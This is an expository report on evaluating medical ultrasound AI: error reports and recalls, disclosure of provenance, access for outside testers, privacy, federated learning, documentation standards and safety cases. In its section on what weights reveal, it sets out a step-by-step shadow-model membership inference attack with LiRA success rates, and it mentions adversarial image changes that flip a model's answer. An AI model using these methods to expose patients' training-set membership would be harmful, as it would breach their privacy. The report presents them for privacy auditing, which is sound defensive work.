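Differences in how often users report errors can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose product A has 20 reports from 2 million scans, and product B has 5 reports from 100,000. Product A has more reports, but B has five times as many per scan. If A's users report 1% of errors and B's users report 10%, then A has made 2,000 errors, or one in 1,000 scans, and B has made 50, or one in 2,000. Product A's error rate is twice B's, but the reports alone would not show this.

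Some errors are also much more likely to be noticed than others. If software labels a leg as an arm, the operator sees it at once, but if it clears a cancerous lump, the mistake may come to light a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software. A lack of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that the software makes few of them. In the UK, many clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, which collects safety reports, covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's analysis of the evidence given to the commission.

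Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 since. TruDi's current owner says no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury. The rise could reflect faulty AI, wider use or greater awareness. An evaluator cannot separate these causes using the reports alone, but can use the reports to identify faults to test for. Reuters linked at least 1,401 reports to devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

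### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence than a complaint because the company or the regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. A recall can be a software update or a change to the instructions, so the product may stay on the market. Reuters summarises a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in which researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. According to Reuters, that is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

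Early recalls are consistent with companies releasing products before finding their faults. But 182 recalls of 60 devices is an average of about three each, so a few products could account for many of them. A recall may also be unrelated to the device's AI, since a scanner with one AI feature counts as an AI device even if the fault is in its power supply.

Recall records are also incomplete, because the FDA depends on companies to report their own recalls and corrections. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, describes an FDA letter to Philips about a voltage problem that could damage ultrasound probes over time. Philips warned its customers in 2022 and fixed the software, but did not report the correction to the agency.

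### The Lumify alert

In October 2026, the FDA issued an early alert about Philips Lumify, a handheld ultrasound system that works with a phone or tablet. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026) reports that the app may fail to recognise a registered probe and block scanning until the user registers it again, which requires Wi-Fi or a mobile signal. Ambulance and aircraft crews may have neither. The cable connection can also fail during a scan. By 29 September, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths associated with the issue, though this does not establish that the issue caused them. Recall Atlas' *Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System recall (Oct 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I, the most serious category.

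The alert did not concern Lumify's AI features. One of them, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, is for FAST scans, quick checks for internal bleeding after an injury. Philips validated it on saved videos from emergency patients, according to *Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System*, an entry in Innolitics' catalogue of FDA clearances. Another entry covers two lung features, which agreed with the reference standard 87.9% and 85.6% of the time. Tests like these use existing scans, so they could not have revealed a fault that prevents scanning.

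Recall Atlas also lists a recall of a larger Philips scanner, the EPIQ Elite, which showed the point where it measured blood flow as shallower than it was. A diagnostic model could interpret such an image correctly and still give a wrong answer about the patient. Evaluators who search only for recalls of the AI software would miss both cases, so they should also search for recalls of the scanner, the probe and the app.

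### The argument over confidential review

The case for keeping the full file confidential is fairly strong. Companies can show a regulator material that they would never publish, including scans that privacy law protects and methods that rivals would copy. If everything became public, some companies might record less or stay out of the market. The regulator's reviewers also see files from many companies, so they can recognise a weak test more easily than a hospital that buys one system every few years. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related point about regulation in general, warning that rules that are too strict or too loose could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools.

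But confidential review depends on the quality of the reviewers, and outsiders cannot check their work. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the agency's main unit for assessing AI were laid off or chose to leave in 2025. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. Better staffing would not answer that objection, because even a careful reviewer of a 510(k) is judging whether the device is equivalent to a predicate.

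Much of what the public summaries omit does not need to be secret. Berg and colleagues disclosed many of these details about the scans used to update Koios DS without releasing any images. Sonio could presumably do the same for its 22,496 test images and publish the subgroup results it already has. Buyers need to know how many hospitals a test set came from to judge whether its results are likely to hold elsewhere, and a rival would learn very little from that number.

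## Releasing a model so that others can check it

A provenance record lets a buyer judge a test, but repeating the test requires some access to the model, the data or both.

### Five ways to give outsiders access

| Option | Checks it permits | Main costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data and weights, with code and training details | All three | Removing patients' identities; losing a commercial advantage | Nobody can undo a privacy leak, and later models may train on the test cases |
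| Weights under agreement | External validation, and a rerun if the test cases come too | Staff and lawyers to handle requests | The developer can refuse, delay or forbid publication of the results |
| Data inside a secure research environment | A rerun, if the weights are there too | Computers, and staff to check whatever leaves | Approval takes so long that the model is out of date |
| Hosted service | External validation | Servers for the developer; permission to send scans out for the tester | The developer changes the model or keeps the scans |
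| Sealed test set run by a third party | External validation, if the test hospitals supplied no training data | Collecting and labelling new scans | Too few cases, too many attempts, or an organiser with a stake in the result |

Model weights are easy to publish without images. *Evaluating machine learning muscle ultrasound models on an external dataset* (Błaż, 2025) offers fine-tuned weights for outlining muscles and a link to instructions, but no scans. Any hospital can try the weights on its own patients. Terms of access vary widely. UltraDINO's weights go only to people who may already use the Danish archive. *IMPACT TorchScript feature extractors for ultrasound*, a repository that repackages published models, leaves out two models because their weights require a sign-in, even though their licences allow copying.

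A secure research environment is a computer system where approved researchers can log in and analyse the scans but not download them. Staff inspect every file before it leaves. Of the four options that keep the scans private, it is the only one that lets outsiders look for calipers, duplicates and wrong labels themselves. They can also retrain the model on the original scans, though this is not an open reproduction because most people cannot get access. Staff can read a table of results, but they cannot tell by looking at a file of the new weights whether it contains traces of patients.

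Sealed tests could be developed from existing research contests. *ISBI 2026 Challenge* announces a contest for a single ultrasound model that can classify, outline, detect and measure. Companies have little reason to enter their products unless buyers require it.

Buyers of a commercial product can probably expect at most a hosted service and a sealed test, since the company keeps its weights and scans private. The company would still need to publish the provenance record.

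### What weights can reveal about patients

Training can leave traces of individual patients in a model's weights. A model has memorised an image if it can reproduce it almost exactly. This is mainly a risk with models that generate images or text, because a system that returns only a risk category cannot output a scan. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) presents DeepSSIM++, software that detects memorised patient images. One measure of its performance is the share of memorised images it catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the others. That error rate may be too high for a large audit, because 100,000 generated images with none memorised would produce 5,000 false alarms for someone to check.

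Membership inference means working out whether a particular scan was in the training set. The attacker must already have the scan, so the attack reveals only that the patient was included. That can still be sensitive, for example if every patient in the dataset had cancer. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains the classic method:

1. The attacker collects similar scans and trains several "shadow models", each on a known part of the collection.
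2. The attacker records how confident each shadow model is on scans it trained on and on scans it didn't.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart by these confidence figures.
4. The attacker submits the patient's scan to the real model and applies the classifier to its answer.

The attack works best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training cases than on new ones. The simplest version labels every case the model gets right as a training case. If the model is right on 95% of training cases and 80% of new ones, this method correctly identifies 95% of the training cases but also mislabels 80% of the new ones. Better attacks can succeed even when the gap in accuracy is small, so a small gap does not prove that patients are safe from the attack.

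An attack is most dangerous when it produces few false positives, so *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) measures how many members of the training data each attack finds at a fixed false positive rate. The results below are for LiRA, one of the two strongest attacks, using 64 shadow models against models fine-tuned on very little data.

| Training examples per class | Members found at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
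|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 54% |

Suppose an attacker has scans of 10,000 women, 100 of whom were in a training set with 16 examples per class. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack flags 97 members and 990 other women, so most of the women it flags were not in the training set. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags 54 members and about 10 others, so most of them were.

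The attacks succeed less often as the number of training examples grows. With the largest training sets in the comparison, one of the simpler attacks found 11% of members at a 10% false positive rate, which is close to guessing. A breast model trained on thousands of cancers should therefore be much safer than the figures for small training sets suggest. But a model fine-tuned on a dozen patients with a rare tumour has a risk near the highest in the table.

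Releasing the weights makes attacks easier. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, attackers can make stronger inferences when they can see the weights or the model's internal signals. A hosted service that returns only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" reveals less than one that returns a precise risk score, but testers need the score to calculate an AUC.

Results on medical models are mixed and hard to transfer to ultrasound. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on a model trained on health records. In 10,000 samples, the attack's scores were slightly higher for patients from the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tests an image generator with an attack that has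 access to its weights, using 43,828 pairs of slices. Each pair has one slice from the training set and a nearby slice from the same patient that was not in the set, so the attack cannot succeed just by picking up differences between patients. The design is careful, but it tests whether the model saw a particular slice, while a patient would want to know whether it saw any of her scans.

None of these studies attacked a diagnostic ultrasound model. A developer thinking of releasing one should run the attacks on it first and publish the results for whole patients as well as single images, because an examination with a dozen frames gives an attacker a dozen chances. If the risk is too high, the developer can add random noise during training to limit any one patient's influence on the weights (differential privacy), though this usually makes the model less accurate.

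Evaluators could also use membership inference to look for signs that a model was trained on a public benchmark, since the attack can target a whole collection of images. A clear signal would be good evidence of leakage, but the lack of one would not rule it out.

### Removing names from ultrasound images

Patients' names more often leak simply because they are printed on the image. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of images from the web, for pregnancy scans. They detected thousands of pieces of private information on the scans, including names and locations. Developers have trained general-purpose image models on collections like this.

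Hospitals store scans as DICOM files. Software can remove identifying details from the file's header by following a published list of fields, but text in the image itself ("burned-in" text) needs a separate search. *QICOM* (2026) describes a free imaging tool that cannot detect such text. The tool therefore rejects any image unless its header marks it as free of burned-in text, with one narrow exception. This is safe as long as the header is correct, but it would exclude many ultrasound images.

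Most methods of removing the text have a weakness on ultrasound:

- **Blanking the edges.** *FedCC* (2026), a study of fetal brain scans, describes blacking out fixed regions around the image, where the scanners put their text. According to the second part of *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, rules like this can miss text on other manufacturers' machines, which may put it elsewhere.
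- **Masking by shape.** With SlicerUltrasound, the user gives the type of probe and marks three or four points, and the software hides everything outside the fan-shaped picture. Three American hospitals have used it on more than 1,000 examinations, according to NA-MIC's *SlicerUltrasound DICOM Anonymizer*. Anything an operator typed inside the fan would remain.
- **Reading the text.** Character recognition can find text anywhere. In the contest that *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) reports, it sometimes removed a patient's last name and left the first, and at other times it painted over anatomy.

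The published success rates are weak evidence of how well deidentification works on ultrasound. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) estimates an overall performance of 99.81% in that contest, but names burned-in text as the most pressing unsolved problem. Very few of the contest's images contained such text. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025), which explains how researchers made such test data, describes adding false names to X-rays and mammograms, but not to ultrasound images.

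A low error rate per image can also mean a high error rate per patient. If software misses a name on 0.5% of images and each examination has 12 images, the chance that at least one still shows the name is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%, if the errors are independent. A release of 1,000 examinations would then expose the names of about 60 people. A person should therefore check every image before a public release, or at least one frame from each video and every frame where the text changes.

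Removing too much identifying information damages the record of where the data came from. *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database* describes an ovarian MRI collection whose patient codes originally began with a code for the hospital. The researchers shuffled the list and issued random numbers so that the codes no longer identified the hospital. They kept the scanner's manufacturer and the year to help control for bias. However, a user who relies on the new numbers cannot hold back one hospital's patients for testing. A random code for each hospital would have preserved the grouping without naming anyone, although a very small hospital might still be recognisable.

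The settings are also worth keeping. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends deleting the fields that identify patients and preserving the technical ones. Someone at the hospital should keep a private table that links the new codes to the old ones, because without it nobody can correct a label later or remove a patient who withdraws consent.

### Training without moving the scans: UltraFedFM

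Federated learning trains one model at several hospitals without collecting their images in one place. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) sets out the standard method, federated averaging. A central server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own images and returns the changed weights. The server averages them, giving each hospital influence in proportion to its number of images, and sends out the result for the next round:

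new weight = (n₁ ÷ n) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × w₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of images at the first hospital, w₁ is the value that hospital returned and n is the total number of images. If hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 images return 2, 3 and 4 for the same weight, the new value is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5.

Averaging model weights is easier than setting up the computer systems to exchange them. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a link between a Dutch and a German centre whose firewalls blocked direct communication. The German site had to upload its weights to a cloud drive, from which a program on the Dutch network collected them for averaging.

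UltraFedFM is the best-known ultrasound model trained by this method. Its developers report pretraining it across 16 institutions in nine countries on about one million images of 19 organs. After fine-tuning, its average AUC for diagnosis was 0.927. They also compared it with seven clinicians on eight diseases, but the published scores are consistent with only about ten cases per disease, so its apparent lead over the clinicians is uncertain.

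The developers' list of UltraFedFM's 16 participants shows that 14 are named research datasets, although Radhachandran and colleagues describe the participants as training on their own private data. Most of the 14 are familiar public datasets, such as EchoNet-Dynamic, COVID-BLUES and FPUS23, which contains scans of an artificial fetus. Together they supply about 719,000 images, or 71% of the total. The other two participants are collections from Sichuan. The UltraBench 2 comparison above therefore should not group UltraFedFM with models trained mostly on private scans, and the model's weak cancer scores there are not evidence about the value of private data.

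The list also suggests that much of the federation was simulated, with the developers treating each dataset as a separate hospital. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but keeping a public dataset on its own server doesn't protect anyone's privacy. The results are better evidence that federated averaging can produce a useful ultrasound model than that 16 hospitals can train one together.

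Publishing the list of participants makes UltraFedFM easier to check than most federated models. An outsider can see that at least seven participants, including the pancreas, liver and nerve collections, also appear in the developers' tests, and can ask whether the developers kept the test images out of pretraining. The largest participant's 235,633 images are private, and it is the only participant listed for eight parts of the body, including the prostate, the uterus and the lymph nodes, so outsiders cannot trace what the model learned about those parts.

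In a real federation, nobody could inspect the pooled data. The server receives only weights, so its operators cannot see whether one hospital put calipers on every cancer image or another mixed up its labels. A patient who visited two hospitals could be in the training set at one and the test set at the other. The organisers can send every hospital the same checking program and publish the counts it returns. This would catch many faults within a hospital, but finding copies between hospitals is harder. Exact digital fingerprints no longer match once someone crops an image, and sharing small thumbnails like those Al Shafi and colleagues compared in BUSI would mean sharing pictures of patients.

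The weights that hospitals send can also leak information. *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (2018), an early study of federated learning on brain tumours, suggested differential privacy as an extra protection. Federated learning removes the need to move scans, but the finished model still needs the same privacy tests as any other.

### What the documentation standards ask for

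Developers can use an existing format for the provenance record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards the next year. Three later standards are specific to health.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | A dataset | Why it exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, suitable uses, and who maintains it |
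| Model cards | A trained model | Intended use, training and test data, results for different groups and conditions, and limitations |
| CLAIM (2024 version) | A paper on AI in medical imaging | 44 items, including the source of the images, the reference standard, how the data were split and any external test |
| TRIPOD+AI | A paper on a clinical prediction model | 27 items, including the patients, the sample size, missing data, fairness and access to data and code |
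| STANDING Together | A health dataset and its use | 29 recommendations on who is in the data, who is missing, known biases, and testing for differences between groups |

A developer of an ultrasound system would need at least a datasheet and a model card, because CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI apply to papers, and a product may change after its paper appears. None of the five was written for ultrasound, so a developer could follow them all without mentioning who chose the frames or how many images of cancers had caliper marks.

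Adherence is poor where researchers have measured it. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) checked 152 papers against the original TRIPOD list. The median paper met 38.7% of the items that applied to it. That list predates the AI version, so the figure is a baseline and does not show the effect of the new standard. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often. For ultrasound, the closest equivalents are the SonoDQS and SonoMQS scores that Alsharid and colleagues gave to public datasets and models.

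A short model card can still be useful. According to the card for *BscanFound*, a foundation model for eye ultrasound, 95.2% of the training images came from the ERDES dataset, and the developers kept the official ERDES test set out of pretraining. They split the other dataset, Oculo, between training and validation. Testers can work out from this that they can fairly test the model on the ERDES test set but not on Oculo. The card omits the number of patients and the makes of scanner.

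It also helps to include a field for what is unknown. The Radiological Society of North America publishes cards with a field called "Missing information". One of them, *Radiographic marker annotations on pelvic radiographs for anonymization*, states in that field that the patients' demographics and the number of sites were not reported. Readers then know that this information is missing from the record and don't have to search the paper for it.

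### An example page

This page describes an imaginary model, Alder Breast 2.1. The model's limits on use follow the advice of Zhang and colleagues, who warn against using a tool built to diagnose breast masses for screening, or applying a model trained on still images to video, without separate validation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, released 4 March 2026; fingerprint of the weights file begins 9c41e7 |
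| Intended use | Advises whether a lump already found on ultrasound in a woman over 18 needs a biopsy; still images only |
| Not for | Screening, video, men, or breasts with implants |
| Training patients | 12,400 women with one lump each, scanned from 2016 to 2022 |
| Hospitals (cancers / lumps) | A: 1,240 / 6,200; B: 615 / 4,100; C: 252 / 2,100 |
| Scanners (cancers / lumps) | GE: 1,190 / 7,000; Samsung: 663 / 3,900; Philips: 254 / 1,500 |
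| Frames | Two perpendicular views per lump, chosen by the operator |
| Marks | Calipers on 61% of cancers and 34% of benign lumps; erased by software before training |
| Caliper test | Adding calipers to 300 unmarked images changed 4 answers |
| Reference standard | Biopsy for all 2,107 cancers and 4,600 benign lumps; two years of follow-up for the other 5,693 |
| Exclusions | 910 lumps: 640 without follow-up, 190 with blurred images, 80 with the wrong side recorded |
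| Other training data | 300,000 public images for pretraining (list attached), including all of BUSI |
| Labels or text from other models | None |
| External test | 1,150 consecutive lumps from two new hospitals, 2023 to 2024; unreadable scans counted as errors |
| Results | Flagged 104 of 115 cancers (90%; 95% interval 84% to 95%); cleared 828 of 1,035 benign lumps (80%) |
| Weakest subgroup | Philips scanners: 12 of 16 cancers flagged |
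| Missing information | Operators' experience; patients' ethnicity at hospital B; scanner software versions before 2018 |
| Access | Hosted testing on request; weights under agreement |

A buyer can tell from this that recognising the scanner would not have helped the model guess the diagnosis, because cancers make up 17% of the lumps on every make of scanner. Recognising the hospital might have helped, because the share ranges from 12% at hospital C to 20% at hospital A. The BUSI dataset is useless for testing this model. A clinic with Philips machines would want to run its own test, since the result of 12 out of 16 on those machines could reflect a real weakness or bad luck.

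The page does not identify any patient or disclose anything about the model's design. Most of the work is recording the facts when the scans come in. Doing it later, such as counting caliper marks in 2026 on images from 2016, takes much longer.

### Signed file lists and version identifiers

A record is useful only if the reader knows which files it describes. EchoVLM's developers released two different models under one name, and Dolphin AI's record score appears under two names. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, prevents this confusion. The SHA-256 algorithm, for example, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one weight produces a completely different one. If the paper, the regulator's summary and the product's information screen all show the same string, they refer to the same weights.

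*IMPACT TorchScript feature extractors for ultrasound* includes a list of fingerprints for every other file in the repository, so a user can confirm with one command that a download is intact. Anyone who can replace a model there could probably replace the list too. A digital signature protects against this. The developer signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact list.

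Two files can have different fingerprints and still contain the same model. When the repository's maintainers rebuilt their files from the same original weights, the new files differed in some bytes but produced exactly the same outputs. Someone who finds a mismatch should run both files on the same scans before accusing anyone of switching the model.

Fingerprints also work for data that must stay private. Before training begins, a developer can publish a fingerprint of the list of test patients. An auditor who later sees the list can confirm that nobody changed it after the results came in. The developer should add a long random string to the list before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could guess short patient numbers, compute their fingerprints and look for a match.

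A signature shows that a record has not changed since someone signed it. If a hospital labelled a cancer as benign, the signed file still contains that error. The fingerprint of the test list proves that the list existed before training, but not that the developer kept those patients out of the training set. To establish that, an independent person has to compare the record with the hospital's own files, at least for a random sample.

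### Trade secrets, misuse and patients' trust

Companies object that openness gives their work to rivals. This is a strong argument for keeping weights and scans private, but not for withholding the counts on a provenance page. The hospitals' names are a borderline case, because a competitor could approach the same hospitals for scans. A company could publish codes in place of the names and give the names to buyers under contract, which would let a buyer choose an independent test site. Some disclosure to users may become compulsory in Europe anyway.

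A second worry is misuse. Kumar and Blaivas point out that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can reverse a model's answer, and such changes are easier to design with access to the weights. The attacker would also have to alter the image between the scanner and the software, and anyone who can do that inside a hospital can cause harm in simpler ways. Unapproved use is more likely. People could run a research model on patients without a doctor, or use a fetal model to learn the sex of a fetus in countries such as India, where disclosing it is illegal because of sex-selective abortion. A licence can ban these uses but cannot stop someone who already has the file. Removing the output for fetal sex would help only until someone retrained the model to restore it. This is a good reason to prefer hosted testing to public weights for fetal models.

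Patients may also object, and their objection is the hardest to answer because they gain least from the release and cannot reverse it. Deleting a woman's images later would not delete copies that others had downloaded, and removing her name reduces the risk to her without giving her a choice. Hospitals can ask for consent to future releases at the time of the scan, and keep older scans in a secure research environment. Secrecy also carries a risk for patients, because a closed model that misses cancers can keep missing them for longer if nobody outside the company can test it. Hosted and sealed tests address that risk without publishing anyone's scan, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse them, even though it is a good reason not to release the data.

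## Building a safety case when the data or the model are closed

The record for Alder Breast 2.1, the imaginary model above, gives the source of the training scans and the result of one outside test. A hospital still has to decide whether to let the software rule out biopsies, and it should be able to defend that decision to a woman who learns too late that she has cancer. A safety case sets out that defence in writing before anyone uses the system.

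### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the software never reports the wrong breast". The evidence is a test result, a design document or a log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. The assumptions are statements the argument relies on without evidence, for example that the operator entered the correct side.

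Nuclear power, railways and air traffic control have used safety cases for years. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, which makes unsupported claims easy to spot. But people can still use a neat diagram to defend a bad decision, so a reviewer should look first for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong.

### Methods for machine learning and medical devices

AMLAS is a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and a 2025 paper describes the method using a self-driving car as its example. Its six stages are meant for the developer to carry out, so a hospital with a closed system can do only some of them.

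| AMLAS stage | What it has to establish | Can a hospital do it for a closed system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the system does, where, and which hazards it could contribute to | Yes |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets that match the safety aims | Yes |
| 3. Data | Suitable data for training and testing | Only for its own test data |
| 4. Training | A sound process for producing the model | No |
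| 5. Verification | That the model meets the targets on new inputs | Yes, by submitting scans |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them as part of the wider system | Yes |

In the second stage of the car example, Paterson and colleagues turn "obey stop signs" into a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. They also list the conditions in which the detector must keep working, such as fog and glare. For ultrasound, the equivalent conditions would be the make of scanner, gain, depth and focus.

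The third stage of AMLAS is to check whether the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Most of the evidence for this would come from the provenance record. If the developer keeps the record secret, the hospital can leave the claims about the data unsupported, ask an independent assessor to read the confidential file, or do much more testing at the fifth stage. The worked example below shows why more testing does not fully replace the record.

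The current edition of ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, judge what remains and keep checking after the product goes on sale. ISO (2026) published a companion guide on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June. The final draft, part of which appears in SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), advises developers to set the criteria for accepting a model before they build it, so that the test results don't influence them. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the testing company NSF praises the guide's table of hazards, which includes overreliance on the software, but finds that the guide rarely specifies how large a risk is acceptable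 or how to measure it.

The new ISO guide excludes large language models and generative AI, and AMLAS was designed mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers. Neither therefore gives developers of report-drafting assistants such as LUMI a ready-made template.

In England, the NHS has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. A manufacturer has to keep a hazard log, appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case report. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product locally.

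These standards matter for closed systems because a hospital has a right to the manufacturer's DCB0129 report, though not to its ISO 14971 file, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. DCB0129 does not apply to software embedded in a physical device, so it would probably cover an assistant in the hospital's image archive but not the same assistant built into a scanner.

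The service calls the standards mandatory, but NHS England describes a weaker duty to "have regard to" them. Newer laws would allow future versions to bind both NHS bodies and software suppliers. NHS England is reviewing the standards, partly because they do not deal adequately with AI. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

### A safety case for Alder Breast 2.1

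Suppose a breast clinic wants to use Alder to reduce unnecessary biopsies. The clinic proposes that a woman can skip a biopsy only if her doctor judges the lump benign or probably benign and Alder also advises against one. A woman who skips the biopsy returns for another scan in six months. The clinic's main claim is that this rule skips a biopsy for at most 1% of the cancers among the women it covers. Doctors and patients should agree on that limit before any test. The claim applies only to version 2.1 of Alder, still images, the clinic's own scanners and women who fit Alder's list of intended users.

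| Hazard | Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | The doctor and Alder together clear at most 1% of cancers | Alder alone cleared 11 of 115 cancers in its external test | A test of the doctor and Alder together |
| Wrong side | The answer always refers to the lump that the doctor examined | Alder copies the side from the examination record and gives no answer if it is blank | A check that the operator entered the right side |
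| Poor image accepted | Alder rejects images that it cannot judge | The external test counted unreadable scans as errors | A test with deliberately bad images, since the developer left blurred ones out of training |
| Over-reliance | Seeing Alder's answer does not make the doctor more likely to clear a cancer | None | A log of doctors' decisions before and after they see the answer |

Missed cancers are a realistic hazard. *Effect of a Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Ultrasound System* describes 110 breast lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough for a biopsy. The AI put 6 of the 32 malignant or atypical ones in BI-RADS categories 1 to 3, which do not normally lead to a biopsy.

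A doctor's second opinion helps, but probably not enough. In the Leeds study described below, doctors put 6 of 32 cancers (19%) in the lower categories. If the clinic's doctors did the same and their mistakes were unrelated to Alder's, both would clear 19% of 9.6%, or 1.8% of cancers. If the doctors and Alder tended to miss the same cancers, the figure could be as high as 9.6%. Even the lower figure is above the 1% limit, so the clinic does not yet have a case for skipping biopsies. It could instead run Alder silently, biopsying as usual and recording what the rule would have done. It should also consider a narrower rule.

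### How many cancers the test needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and for small values it is approximately:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the clinic therefore needs to test about 300 cancers with no misses. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.) If 1% of patients have cancer, finding 300 cancers takes about 30,000 patients. If 10% of lumps are cancers, as in Alder's external test, it takes about 3,000 lumps.

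A good system can also fail this test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 cancers. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the clinic would then need more than 470 cancers in total, with no further misses, to bring the limit below 1%.

The closest real example is the Leeds study, *Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026). It tested a rule that would let a woman of 35 or under skip a biopsy if the doctor rated the lump U2 (benign) or U3 (indeterminate or probably benign) and the AI, Koios DS, rated it BI-RADS 2 (benign). Every woman in the study had the biopsy anyway. The rule would have avoided 87 of 151 biopsies, and all 87 lumps were benign.

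Based on that result, the chance that a cleared lump is cancer has an upper limit of 4.2%. (Sharma and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher limit than 3 ÷ n.) The share of cancers that the rule would miss is much less certain and could be as high as 52%, because the younger women had only five cancers between them. Another 27 patients over 35 had cancer, but they don't reduce this uncertainty, because under the rule they would all have had a biopsy whatever Koios advised. Including them in the total would make the rule look safer without changing anyone's risk.

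Leeds does about 400 biopsies a year in this age group. With cancer in 3.3% of the lumps, collecting 300 cancers there would take about 23 years, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. *Exploring the Application of Contrast‐Enhanced Ultrasound in ACR BI‐RADS 4A Lesions* reports a Chinese study of lumps with a low suspicion of cancer, in which several centres enrolled 1,595 patients in a year. Of the 1,340 lesions in the main analysis, 118 were malignant. At that pace, collecting 300 cancers would take about two and a half years.

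Even a test on 300 cancers gives little information about rare types. If 15 of the cancers are of one rare type and the system finds all 15, its miss rate for that type could still be 18%.

### Why rare failures need design evidence

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to measure. To show that a wrong-side error reaches fewer than one report in 100,000, the clinic would need 300,000 examinations with no such error. It could manage with far fewer by adding a check that compares the side in Alder's answer with the side in the examination record. Staff can test the check with deliberate mismatches. If it catches all 300 out of 300, it probably misses fewer than 1%. Another 3,000 ordinary examinations with no wrong-side error by Alder would put the software's own error rate below one in 1,000. Together, the results suggest that fewer than one report in 100,000 would contain a wrong-side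 error, provided that the check does not tend to fail in the same cases as the software.

Such checks are useful for closed systems because they can be separate from the model. The hospital can inspect and test them without access to the model's weights, and an update to the model won't necessarily affect them.

The rule for combining images is another design choice. Elnaeem describes a simulation on stored scans of BI-RADS 4A lesions, all of which doctors had biopsied. When women could skip biopsy only if the AI rated both perpendicular views as possibly benign, the biopsy rate fell to 67.4% and the rule missed no cancers. When one such rating was enough, more women avoided biopsy, but the rule missed two cancers.

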